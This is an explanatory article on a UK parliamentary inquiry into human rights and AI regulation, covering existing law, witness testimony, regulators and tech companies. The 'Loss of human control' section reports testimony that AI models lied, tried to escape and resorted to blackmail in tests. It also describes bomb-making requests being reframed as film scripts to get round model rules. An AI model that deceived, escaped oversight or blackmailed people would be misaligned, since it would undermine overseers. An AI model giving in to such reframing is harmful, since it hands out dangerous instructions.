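# The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI

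## The committee, its questions and the law it examined

The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) is a parliamentary committee that examines human rights matters in the United Kingdom. The House of Commons and the House of Lords each appoint up to six members. In July 2025 the committee opened an inquiry into whether existing law protects human rights when organisations build and use artificial intelligence. On 14 September 2026 it published its conclusion that the law does not, and it asked the government for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

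### What the committee can do

The inquiry's final report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), opens with the committee's remit. It covers human rights in the UK, but not individual cases. It also covers remedial orders, which ministers use to amend legislation that a court has found incompatible with human rights. The committee can require witnesses to hand over documents and can appoint outside advisers. No party had a majority on the committee when the report came out. Labour, the governing party, held six of the twelve seats, the Conservatives held three, the Liberal Democrats held two, and a crossbencher (a peer with no party) held the last.

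The committee has no power over the government. According to the UK Parliament's guide *Select Committees*, the government has undertaken to reply to a report within two months "when possible", and can ask the committee for more time. Ministers can reject every recommendation in that reply. In this case the two months ran until mid-November 2026.

Several other committees had already worked on AI, including the Lords committee on AI weapons and the Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. The JCHR justified another inquiry on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology and its own remit cuts across departments. This is a fair point, because a Commons departmental committee follows one ministry. A benefits fraud detector, a police face scanner and a hiring tool would normally go to three different sets of MPs, although the rights at stake are much the same, mainly privacy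 but also freedom from discrimination.

### The timeline

The committee held its first hearing on 2 July 2025, before it formally launched the inquiry. Lord Alton of Liverpool, who chaired the committee through all its hearings, questioned David Leslie, a professor of AI ethics, and Ravi Naik, a data rights solicitor. The committee published the transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), on 16 July. It launched the inquiry and called for written evidence on 25 July, with a deadline six weeks later, on 5 September. It received more than 70 submissions.

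Hearings resumed in the autumn. At the last one, on 25 February 2026, the committee heard from Meta, Microsoft and the Minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, according to the UK Parliament's web page for the inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee says it held ten oral evidence sessions in all. Its special adviser was Professor Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham, who works across law and computer science. Special advisers are outside specialists, often academics, whom a committee pays by the day.

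The final text came more than six months after the last hearing. In that time a new Prime Minister took office, and on 20 July 2026 Narayan rose from junior minister to Minister of State with a seat at Cabinet meetings. The committee took his staying in the job as a sign that its evidence was still relevant. It also acknowledged many high-profile developments in AI since it stopped taking evidence, and said it might return to the subject.

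The committee agreed the report on 9 September 2026, with Lord Alton in the chair and ten members present, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade news site PPC Land. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, became chair that day, so he was the public face of the report when it came out on 14 September.

### The terms of reference

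The call for evidence contained nine questions in three groups. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, reproduced them all in its submission.

The first group holds a single question: how can AI affect individual rights, for good or ill? The committee named three areas of particular interest:

- privacy and the use of data;
- discrimination and bias;
- effective remedies, meaning whether a person whose rights were breached can challenge the breach and obtain redress.

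The second group of questions concerns existing law and policy. The committee asked how far the UK's legal framework protects human rights in relation to AI, and whether the AI Opportunities Action Plan is robust enough on human rights. The government commissioned the plan and published it in January 2025. It is mainly about growth, and includes zones for building data centres, public datasets for AI companies, and yearly reports from every regulator on how it has helped AI-driven innovation. The consultancy Handley Gill told the committee in September 2025 that neither the plan nor the government's response to it mentions human rights, apart from a reference to privacy in connection with a proposed National Data Library.

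The remaining six questions are about what might change:

- What would future legislation need to contain? Should private companies meet the same human rights standards as public bodies, and do different kinds of AI need different rules?
- Who should be accountable for breaches, and where in the process of developing, deploying and using AI should liability arise?
- How can regulation keep pace with the technology, including AI agents that act with little supervision?
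- How should it deal with the international nature of AI, and with malign use by foreign regimes?
- How much difference would the Council of Europe's treaty on AI make?
- What can the UK learn from other jurisdictions, such as the European Union?

Lord Alton had read out a draft of these terms at the July hearing. The draft included a question on whether public and private users of AI should be treated differently, but none on who along the AI supply chain (the organisations that build, adapt, supply and use a system) should be liable for a breach. That question was added later, and liability became one of the main subjects of the final report.

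The committee excluded social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms from the inquiry's scope, according to the law firm Wiggin in *Inquiry launched into AI and human rights*. This limit was hard to keep to in practice. Much of the WITNESS submission is about deepfakes and trust in video, and the final report lists sexualised deepfakes of women and girls among the harms the committee heard about.

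### The law already in force

No UK statute regulates AI as such, but general laws cover some uses of AI by some organisations. For each law, it matters whether it binds the developer (the organisation that designs, trains or supplies a system) or the deployer (the one that uses it in its own work), and whether it applies before the system is in use or only afterwards.

The Human Rights Act 1998 has been in force since October 2000 and, according to the campaign group Rights & Security International, provides the legal framework in the UK for the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. It binds public authorities, and it binds private companies only when they carry out functions of a public nature. A police force that scans faces in the street must therefore respect the right to privacy, but the company that trained the face-matching model generally has no such duty under the Act,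 and neither does a supermarket running the same software. The Act also has some indirect effect on private parties, because courts must read other legislation compatibly with human rights where they can. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the Minister for AI listed the Act among the laws to which AI developers are subject, although for most developers that is true only in this indirect sense.

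The Act mostly applies when a system is used, and somebody has to go to court to enforce it. In September 2025, Handley Gill gave the example of Shaun Thompson, a member of the public, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who were seeking judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the statutory body whose remit covers both the Human Rights Act and the Equality Act, had permission to intervene and argued that the force's policy breached the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. Yet no regulator had taken public action against the force. Handley Gill complained that it should not take a private lawsuit to make a regulator's view public.

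**The Equality Act 2010** applies more widely in the private sector. It forbids employers, service providers and public bodies from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and disability. Its ban on indirect discrimination is probably the most important part for AI. An organisation discriminates indirectly when it applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify it. An employer could do this unintentionally by using a CV-screening tool that rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. A rejected applicant would ordinarily bring a claim against the employer, even though the employer may have had no way to check how the developer built the tool.

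Under the same Act, public bodies also have a public sector equality duty, which requires them to have due regard to equality in everything they do, including deciding what technology to adopt. This duty therefore applies before a system goes live, but it falls on the public body buying the system, not the company selling it.

**Data protection law** (the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018) is the main exception to the pattern. It applies to any organisation, public or private, that handles personal data, so it covers both a developer that trains a model on such data and a deployer that enters people's details into the finished product. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, described the ICO to the committee as a "whole-economy regulator". The law offers little protection when a system does harm without processing personal data.

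Data protection law also contains the only UK rules specifically for automated decision-making, meaning decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. Parliament rewrote those rules as the inquiry was getting under way. Under the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, an organisation could make an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone only if a contract required it, another law authorised it, or the person had given explicit consent. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make such decisions on nearly any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided they tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and give them access to a human who can intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

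Carlo, a campaigner, told the committee in November 2025 that the government's commercial outlook and the new Act had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported. Safeguards remain, but they help a person after the decision, whereas the old rule would often have prohibited the decision altogether. Much also depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. A decision falls outside these rules if an official really considers the case, but it should stay within them if the official simply clicks "approve" on every case.

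### The sector-based approach

In a white paper of March 2023, the then Conservative government deliberately chose this patchwork over a single AI law and a single AI regulator. It set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest outcomes) and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields, using the powers they already had. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the basic arrangement. The case for it is that regulators already know their fields, such as banking for the Financial Conduct Authority and data for the ICO, and that a rule about a specific harm is easier to write well than a rule about "AI".

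However, the white paper placed no legal duty on anyone. The EHRC objected at the time that it gave human rights too little emphasis. Computer Weekly reported the commission's finding that the white paper mentioned them explicitly only under the fairness principle, and only in relation to discrimination. The approach also leaves no one responsible for resolving harms that fall outside every regulator's remit or within several at once.

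The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, doesn't fill the gap either. The committee pointed out in its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that AISI has no statutory power and that developers take part voluntarily. It cannot demand a model for testing or stop a release. It is also not independent of ministers. It issued the government announcement *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the Cabinet Office and others.

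### The treaty the UK signed

The Council of Europe is the 46-country human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and is separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This "Framework Convention" covers AI systems from design to decommissioning.

The UK has signed the Framework Convention but has not ratified it. A signature declares that a state intends to join and commits it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the state is bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has come into force. Coming into force takes five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and Handley Gill noted in September 2025 that there had been none. Even if the UK ratified, people could not sue over a breach in British courts until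 Parliament had written the treaty into domestic law. Handley Gill thought that the Convention goes beyond existing UK law and would need legislation. Such legislation would in many cases let people hold both developers and deployers to account.

How much they would gain depends on how the UK implemented the treaty. It leaves states a lot of freedom in how they regulate private companies, whether through legislation, administrative measures or other means, according to Innovation News Network's *Council of Europe*. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the drafters had lowered the level of protection during the negotiations. A government could probably ratify the treaty and change fairly little, which is presumably why the committee asked how much difference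 it would make.

### The promised legislation

The government had already undertaken to legislate on part of this. Ministers write the King's Speech, which the monarch reads to Parliament, to set out the government's programme. In the speech of 17 July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. By September 2025 Handley Gill had pointed out that no such legislation had appeared, and there was still no AI Bill when the committee reported a year later.

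The committee's central demand goes beyond what ministers had already promised, although Rijo writes that they had promised it. The 2024 wording of the promise covers only a handful of companies developing the most advanced AI, and it doesn't mention human rights. A Bill that followed that wording exactly might not have covered the software an employer uses to sift job applications, or the system a government department uses to look for benefit fraud.

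## Evidence from experts, campaigners and AI start-ups

By mid-January 2026 the committee had held four hearings with academics, lawyers, campaigners and people who build AI or advise on it. Seventeen witnesses appeared:

- 2 July 2025: David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London and the Alan Turing Institute, and Ravi Naik of the law firm AWO.
- 29 October 2025, first panel: Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton; Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society; and Kevin Fong, a doctor who presents a BBC podcast about AI.
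- 29 October 2025, second panel: tèmítópé lasade-anderson of Glitch, a charity that works on technology and discrimination against black women; Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK; Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International; and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch.
- 17 December 2025, first panel: Ellen Lefley of the law reform charity JUSTICE; the barrister Louise Hooper; and Janis Wong of the Law Society, which represents solicitors.
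- 17 December 2025, second panel: Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania.
- 14 January 2026: James Drayson, whose London start-up Locai Labs adapts open-source language models; Kay Firth-Butterfield, a consultant on responsible AI; and Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit developer that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded.

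Campaigners and lawyers made up nearly half of the seventeen witnesses. Drayson was the only one who ran a company with a chatbot on the market. Regulators and large technology companies gave evidence later, but no police force appeared alongside the four campaigners in October to respond to them, and Lord Sewell complained that none of the four presented AI as potentially helpful. No benefit claimant, asylum seeker, patient or prisoner described their own case on these panels. The Prison Reform Trust, in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry on human rights*, urged the committee to question ministers or officials from the Ministry of Justice, because the ministry's plans for AI could affect the rights to life and liberty of people in custody.

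Witnesses of this kind can show that a harm happens and how the law fails to address it, but they can rarely show how common it is. Carlo told the committee that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefits reviews, then that a "significant proportion" of the people it flagged were flagged in error. She didn't give the total number flagged, so nobody can work out an error rate from her evidence or compare it with that of human officials. Lasade-anderson cited research by the advocacy group #MyImageMyChoice, which found that 98% of deepfakes online were sexually explicit and that 99% depicted women. The number of women who suffered this abuse can't be worked out from those percentages.

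### Equality: the liver transplant score

Carlo's most serious example came from the NHS, where the transplant benefit score helps determine which patients are offered a donated liver. Sarah Meredith, a young woman, needed a transplant but received no offer. She and her family did their own research, discovered the score, and realised that changing other details about her would not affect the result. Her age was the problem because the tool favoured older patients. Carlo, who recommended a Financial Times article on the case, said that nobody had fully informed patients, no human oversaw the score, and there was no appeals process.

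This case is better evidence of secrecy than of discrimination. The Equality Act covers age, but it lets an organisation treat age groups differently if it can justify doing so, and any method of allocating scarce livers will rank some patients below others. Still, Meredith had to reconstruct how the score worked before she could argue about whether it was justified.

Discrimination is harder to spot when a system doesn't use a protected characteristic directly. Durham Constabulary built a tool called HART, which scored a suspect's risk of reoffending before officers chose between prosecution and a rehabilitation programme. Big Brother Watch found that postcode carried significant weight in the score. Lasade-Anderson said that people in poorer areas tend to have more contact with the police, so a tool trained on police records is likely to recommend more policing of the same areas. Ruiz Diaz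 called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since fairer data would have to come from fairer policing.

The witnesses disagreed about how much of this developers can fix. Leslie told the committee that checking the enormous datasets behind generative AI for bias is almost impossible, and that a stereotype has no single source in the data that a developer could delete. Smaller datasets are more manageable, but he warned that a system with 80% accuracy overall might be 98% accurate for one group and 40% for another. A developer who measures accuracy only across the whole population will miss the difference.

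Drayson was more optimistic. He told the committee that developers can reduce bias by retraining a finished model on better examples, and that Locai Labs had done this with a Chinese model, cutting its censorship from 50% to 10%. This evidence is thin because Locai created both the retraining data and the benchmark, and because political censorship is a different problem from a model that ranks patients or job applicants unfairly.

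Some of the witnesses' best examples were quite simple pieces of software. Naik had worked on a case about the Gangs Matrix, which ranked people by their supposed likelihood of belonging to a gang, and he called it "very rudimentary". Carlo said she was including automated decision-making as well as AI. This makes an AI Bill harder to draft, because a narrow definition of AI could leave out the tools that prompted the complaint, while a broad one, as Wong warned the committee, could cover low-risk software that nobody wants to regulate.

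### Privacy: live facial recognition

In live facial recognition, police point cameras at a public place and software compares every passing face with a watchlist. The software alerts officers if a face is similar enough to one on the list. Carlo estimated from police figures that by late October 2025, forces had scanned around 3 million people's faces that year, and that fewer than 0.1% of the scans had led to a positive identification and an arrest.

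By Carlo's estimate, the police scan at least a thousand people for each arrest. That low arrest rate doesn't show that the software is inaccurate, because most people who walk down a street aren't wanted by the police. Pirlot de Corbion argued that a camera that identifies people is much more intrusive than ordinary CCTV, and that people who lose their anonymity may stay away from a protest or take a different route to work.

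Mistakes cause a more obvious harm. Carlo recalled an early deployment at the Notting Hill Carnival where 99 of about 100 alerts were wrong. She had also watched officers at London Bridge stop Shaun Thompson, the anti-knife-crime campaigner whose legal challenge she joined, and hold him for about half an hour after a false match.

Two members of the committee challenged this. Afzal Khan asked whether better technology would remove the errors, and Lord Sewell asked whether accurate software might be fairer than a police officer's instinct. Carlo conceded that the Metropolitan Police's algorithm now makes far fewer mistakes. The force had asked the National Physical Laboratory to study bias, and the study found no statistically significant racial difference at a certain alert threshold. Carlo objected that the trial was very small, and that even a small error margin would soon affect tens of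 thousands of people if police used the system constantly and nationwide. The first objection is a good one, since a small trial can easily miss a real difference. The second depends on the error rate. With 3 million scans, the rate would have to be nearly 1% to affect tens of thousands of people, and Carlo didn't claim that the current software's rate is that high.

She mainly argued that accuracy isn't the central issue. Nobody would accept officers taking a fingerprint from everyone at Westminster station and promising to throw it away afterwards, she said, and the speed of facial recognition makes it more intrusive. Amnesty holds that mass facial recognition is incompatible with human rights, however well it works. People who hold this view have little reason to welcome better software, since it would probably encourage the police to use facial recognition more.

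Lasade-Anderson said that people can't realistically opt out of a scan when a police van is parked on their street. Lefley said that the 43 territorial forces write their own policies and often rely on suppliers' marketing claims about reliability, with no central capacity to test the software on police data. In 2020 the courts ruled against one use of the technology, in a case that Ed Bridges brought with support from the campaign group Liberty, but Birtwistle said that the government was only now about to consult on regulation. He added that police were among those asking for regulation, because many forces were privately nervous about making these judgments themselves.

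### Effective remedy: a match that the suspect never hears about

Police also use facial recognition after the event, by running a still image through a database. According to Lefley, the Home Office released evidence two weeks before the December hearing that algorithms in use for over a year were "100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women". This is a serious disparity, but the ratio doesn't show how often the system fails. The error rates could be one in 100,000 for white women and one in 1,000 for black women, or one in 1,000 and one in ten.

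If facial recognition software wrongly matches a black woman to an image and officers arrest her, the police have no obligation to tell her that they used it, so she can't find out whether a match contributed to the intelligence against her. If she did find out, she would need an evaluation of the software to argue that it discriminates, and then the time and money for a judicial review. Lefley said there had been only one court case about police facial recognition, and blamed the cost and difficulty of going to court.

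She also pointed out that the new rules on automated decision-making give people no equivalent right to information when a human makes the decision with AI's help. That leaves out arrests and many decisions on benefits and immigration.

Claims against private companies run into different problems. Fong described a Norwegian man who asked a chatbot what it knew about him. It replied, falsely, that he had murdered two of his three children and tried to murder the third. It also gave his correct home town and his children's approximate ages. He complained to the company, got little response, and took legal action. In the UK, Naik said, a case against a private actor can cost seven figures, and legal aid exists mainly for cases against the state. He said he sometimes has to advise people with good cases not to sue, even if his firm would work for free, because they could still have to pay the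 other side's costs.

Both Naik and Birtwistle cited AWO's study for the Ada Lovelace Institute. AWO's lawyers took four hypothetical uses of AI and checked which laws would protect people in each. Naik showed the committee a colour-coded table with a lot of red and little green, and Birtwistle said the study found that legal routes to redress "will not function in most cases for most people". Their accounts count as one piece of evidence because they came from AWO and its client. The study is useful on how the law works, but it has no data on how many real people tried to get redress and failed.

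Most witnesses wanted developers to carry more responsibility. Birtwistle explained that bias in a large model spreads to every product that other companies build on it, and that those companies often can't audit the model. Hooper thought it wrong to hold deployers responsible for risks that a developer had created and not properly explained. Lefley compared AI to knives, noting that the law restricts who can make, sell and buy them, and what people do with them.

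Firth-Butterfield suggested compulsory insurance, which would leave actuaries to price the risk. However, Hooper had told the committee a month earlier that US insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude widespread AI liabilities because they couldn't quantify them. If insurers won't offer cover, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban on the uses that require it. Firth-Butterfield might accept that outcome, since she called compulsory insurance "maybe the fastest way of slowing down".

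Witnesses agreed less on who should enforce all this. Leslie thought the gaps in transparency and accountability would be easy to close by requiring developers to document their decisions from design onwards. Naik disagreed, saying that regulators already struggle to act on complaints and that a record that helps a regulator may be useless to a member of the public. He pointed to the idea of an AI ombudsman that could settle complaints for free. Ruiz Diaz doubted that a single AI regulator could handle everything from facial recognition to benefits, and cited the state of England's rivers as a reason not to expect too much from regulators. Lefley preferred to keep the existing regulators and add an authority to look for gaps between them, as in a Private Member's Bill from Lord Holmes.

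Witnesses had stronger evidence that the public wants regulation, though they cited different findings. Birtwistle said that 72% of people in his institute's research named regulation as what would most increase their comfort with AI, up ten percentage points in two years. Fong said that 72% wanted more regulation, citing an Oxford Internet Institute survey of over 3,700 people. Only Fong's figure directly measures demand for new rules.

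### Loss of human control

The second panel in December dealt with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in general. Sir Desmond Swayne asked both witnesses how worried they were, on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven, and Mollick said four or five.

Yampolskiy told the committee that prediction markets expected AI to match humans at any job done on a computer between 2027 and 2030, depending on the definition, and put the chance of this at about 90%. He thought that AI would then be able to improve itself and become superintelligent soon after. He said that no company had published a method for controlling such a system, and that existing models had lied, tried to escape and resorted to blackmail in tests. He wanted the UK to ban the development of superintelligence until someone could show how to control it, but to allow narrow systems, such as those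 that predict how proteins fold. He said regulators could tell narrow systems from general ones by their training data, because a general system needs data on nearly everything. He admitted that his measures would at best delay the problem.

Mollick was more sceptical about superintelligence but didn't trust anyone's forecasts, including his own. He said that in 2022 the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%, but two companies' systems did it in 2025. He also described GDPval, an OpenAI study in which experts with an average of 14 years' experience set typical tasks from their own fields. Other experts did the tasks, which usually took them four to eight hours or more, and a third group compared their work with AI's without knowing which was which. In summer 2025, the graders preferred the best model's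 work about 48% of the time. By December, the figure for a newer model was over 70%.

These results are hard to reconcile with earlier evidence to the committee. Fong had said in October that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was "way down the line". He was more worried about AI that passes for a person, and gave the example of a US eating disorders charity whose chatbot advised patients to restrict calories. Leslie had gone further in July, saying that researchers generally regard claims about AGI as "unscientific, vague and misleading", that language models are statistical tools without agency, and that companies use the race with China to argue against regulation.

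Leslie's political point is fair, but his scientific one doesn't really answer Yampolskiy, because a system can be dangerous and hard to control without having agency in any deep sense. Serban's evidence in January is relevant because it concerned models that people already use. He said that developers don't fully understand these models and mostly fix problems one at a time. If a model explains how to build a bomb, the company adds a rule against it. Users then ask for the same instructions as part of a film script, and the company has to add another rule. He compared this to taping over holes in an infinitely large roof.

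Serban wanted independent auditors to have full access to models, training data and the companies' internal processes. He said a boss at a leading company had ordered an engineer to release a model that had failed its tests, but he didn't name the company, so the committee couldn't check this. LawZero also has an interest here, as it is building a safety layer for other companies' models. Even so, such audits look worthwhile whether Yampolskiy or Leslie is right, since the same access would help an auditor find both racial bias and deceptive behaviour.

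Mollick argued that the government has to work on both problems at once, and that his five shouldn't discourage anyone from listening to "the 11s". He disagreed with Yampolskiy mainly about method. He thought it very hard to predict the bad effects of AI, and recommended a body that stays close to the frontier and responds quickly when harms appear. This would suit something like AI companionship, where he said the evidence on mental health pointed both ways, but it wouldn't help much with a system that humans had already lost control of.

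### Proposals in the written evidence

The written submissions were often more specific about the law. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) called on the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention promptly. It also wanted one flexible set of rules for the public and private sectors, without blanket exemptions for any sector, and an independent agency to assess risks continuously. Ruiz Diaz similarly said in person that ratification would force the UK to act, and that the government should use the opportunity to do more than the minimum.

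Privacy International (2025) complained that the government had missed opportunities for nearly a decade to create a legal basis for AI tools while continuing to push their deployment. At the October hearing, Pirlot de Corbion asked for binding law that covers both personal and non-personal data, because AI can infer personal facts from non-personal data. This would address a real limit of data protection law, which ECNL's plan would address only if its new framework also covered non-personal data.

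Both proposals mainly aim to prevent harm. The University of Hertfordshire's submission, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026), also includes a preventive measure, mandatory bias assessments for high-risk systems, but its most distinctive idea is a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination.

This would affect, for example, a job applicant who thinks that CV-screening software rejected her because of her ethnicity. Under the Equality Act, the employer has to show that it didn't discriminate only if she first proves facts from which a court could conclude that it did. If a human had interviewed her, those facts might be a remark or a pattern of hiring, but with software she would probably need rejection rates by ethnic group or the results of bias tests, which the employer or the developer holds. In *Proving algorithmic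 discrimination in government decision-making*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) had raised the same difficulty about algorithms in the public sector.

A full reversal of the burden of proof would remove the first step. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, had already drafted a version for workplace claims in a 2024 model bill. If a worker alleged that an employer's reliance on AI had led to discrimination, the court would have to find against the employer unless the employer proved otherwise. Employers would then have a strong reason to demand test results before buying an AI system.

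An employer may be unable to prove anything about a product it didn't build, so the TUC's draft includes a defence for employers who neither created nor modified the system and who audited it for discrimination before using it. But an employer could then use a discriminatory tool and win the case because of its audit, leaving the applicant with nobody to claim against unless the developer was also liable. She would still need to know that software had screened her CV.

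## Evidence from regulators, large technology companies and the Minister for AI

The committee's last three hearings on AI were with people whose work the earlier witnesses had criticised. It questioned Google on 21 January 2026, three regulators on 4 February, and Meta, Microsoft and the Minister for AI on 25 February. These witnesses had first-hand knowledge of their own powers and products, which few of the campaigners could have. They also had an interest in how the committee judged them, so their admissions are more useful than their reassurances. Companies would rather not be liable, regulators don't want to look ineffective, and a minister has a policy to defend.

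### What each regulator can do

The powers that Ofcom, the communications regulator, has over AI depend on the type of service. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content, search services and pornography providers. Ofcom can make those services deal with illegal content and protect children from some legal content. It can fine them or ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service, although it hadn't yet asked a court to do this. Ofcom was investigating X over the chatbot Grok, partly to find out whether the company had properly considered people's privacy.

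Some chatbots and image generators don't fit neatly into any of those categories. Ofcom can't do much about AI-generated falsehoods either. At the start of the hearing, Breeze couldn't think of anything that fell outside all three regulators' remits. But when Peter Swallow MP asked about misinformation, Breeze said that Parliament had deliberately left out legal content that harms only adults, and that he knew of no other UK body that regulates it. A fake video meant to sway an election might amount to the crime of foreign interference, but Ofcom would need reasonable grounds for linking it to a foreign actor.

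Ofcom has about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and Breeze said it had the resources to keep up. Ofcom has no powers over how developers build their models, so Breeze valued its contact with the AI Security Institute (AISI).

The ICO, the data protection regulator, can act further up the supply chain. William Malcolm said it had the powers it needed wherever harm involved personal data. It was also about to gain new powers, including to compel witnesses and to make a company pay for a third party's technical report. He said only that the ICO could always do more with more money.

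Malcolm was less certain about how data protection law applies to AI models. People can ask an organisation to delete their data, but the organisation can't delete what a trained model has learned from it, so the regulator has to decide which filters and blocks are an adequate substitute. Organisations are also supposed to use no more data than they need, but Malcolm said using less can make a model more biased.

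Alex Sobel asked Malcolm whether the developer of a foundation model (a general model that other companies build into their products) could be held to account over personal data scraped from the internet. Malcolm said that the principles of data protection had stood the test of time, and later accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models". When Sobel asked who regulates software said to read people's emotions, Malcolm spoke about AI agents instead.

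The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has a broad remit but little money. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said it has strong powers to gather evidence and can examine the data behind a system that appears to discriminate. Its enforcement powers are stronger under the Equality Act than under the Human Rights Act. In 2012 the government set its budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum needed for its statutory functions, and has kept it there, though a small increase is expected in the coming financial year. Stephenson called this a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation.

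The EHRC had earlier said that it would need extra funds to apply the white paper's five principles and had received none, according to Local Government Lawyer. Stephenson added that the government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity before its spending review, but had never done so with the EHRC. She said that with more money the commission could look at AI in social security and criminal justice, which are less well regulated than healthcare.

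Carlo, one of the campaigners, had not been able to give an error rate for benefits reviews at the Department for Work and Pensions, but Stephenson gave one for a similar system at HMRC, the tax authority. HMRC used AI to look for people who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, they had not left permanently. Some may have come home across the Irish land border, where the data did not record their return.

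She also cited a Home Office report that found false match rates of up to 9.9% for black women in the police's retrospective facial recognition. If Lefley's claim of a hundredfold gap came from the same tests, the rate for white women was around 0.1%, and the rate for black women was high enough to matter a great deal in an ordinary investigation.

The EHRC and the campaigners agreed that legal action can be too expensive for individuals. The EHRC had supported an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software didn't recognise him. Stephenson said the driver could not have afforded the case himself.

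### At least 13 regulators and nobody in charge

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that at least 13 regulators have some remit over AI and that none is dedicated to it. The number seems to come from 2024. Lord Holmes, the peer behind the Private Member's Bill that Lefley favoured, said the science department identified 13 regulators that year that should take "strategic approaches" to AI. By January 2026 the government was writing to 19. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the government had asked each regulator in these letters to publish a plan by May for enabling safe innovation with AI, and to report every year on how it had helped growth. He didn't mention any request to look for harms that no regulator covers.

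Each regulator works under its own statute, so one product can concern several of them, and none can tell the others what to do. Breeze said that somebody would have to work out which regulator deals with companionship and therapy chatbots. For now, regulators rely on goodwill to settle such questions. Ofcom and the ICO share an office and were working together on Grok. Both belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, along with the competition and financial regulators.

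The EHRC isn't a member of the forum, although the two have worked together on a one-off project on fairness in AI. Breeze thought four members was about right, because a larger group is harder to coordinate. He may be right, but the current membership leaves the regulator with the human rights remit outside the main forum for joint work on AI.

Holmes writes that regulators without AI expertise "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". This is unfair to Ofcom, which has specialist staff, but closer to the truth in schools. Education regulators have no explicit remit over the technology used there, according to evidence the UK Parliament published from the October hearing.

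Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines, which also do a lot of good and can do a lot of damage. She said nobody would dream of having no medicines regulator, and asked whether any of the three could approve or reject a new AI product in advance. Stephenson said the EHRC couldn't. Malcolm said organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but that the ICO has no veto.

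Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single new regulator. Their answers in the transcript are more guarded. Breeze said that if there were such a body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise, and Stephenson wanted the government to fund the existing regulators first. The regulators were not neutral on this question, because a new regulator could take over part of their work.

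### The companies' own checks

Google, Meta and Microsoft described broadly similar processes for testing a model before release, reviewing the risks internally and monitoring the product once people are using it. Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the company follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Google judges a possible harm by its scale, its scope and whether anyone could put it right, and its executives oversee the risks before launch.

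Meta and Microsoft gave their accounts in the first of two transcripts from 25 February, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, said that the company weighs the risks and benefits of proposed changes involving AI, and hires people to try to provoke biased answers from its models. Ginny Badanes, who runs Microsoft's Tech for Society programme, said that an independent assessment had identified five main human rights risks for the company:

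- bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up);
- misuse and unsafe deployment;
- working conditions in the AI supply chain;
- environmental impacts;
- unequal access to AI.

Badanes also said that Microsoft tests its models separately for different groups of people. Such testing is the right response to Leslie's warning about overall accuracy scores, but she gave no results. None of the three witnesses named a product that their company's checks had stopped or delayed, so the committee had to take it on trust that the checks change anything.

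Lord Alton asked Walden about a newspaper report that Google was encouraging children to turn off parental controls. She had not seen the report. Google later wrote to the committee that a planned update would require children to get a parent's approval before turning off supervision.

Sherman argued that outsiders don't have to trust Meta, because anyone can download its open models and see how they work. He called such a model "a glass box instead of a black box". Serban had told the committee a month earlier that even developers don't fully understand their models. Open access lets independent researchers run tests without asking permission, but they may still be unable to tell why a model rejected a particular job applicant.

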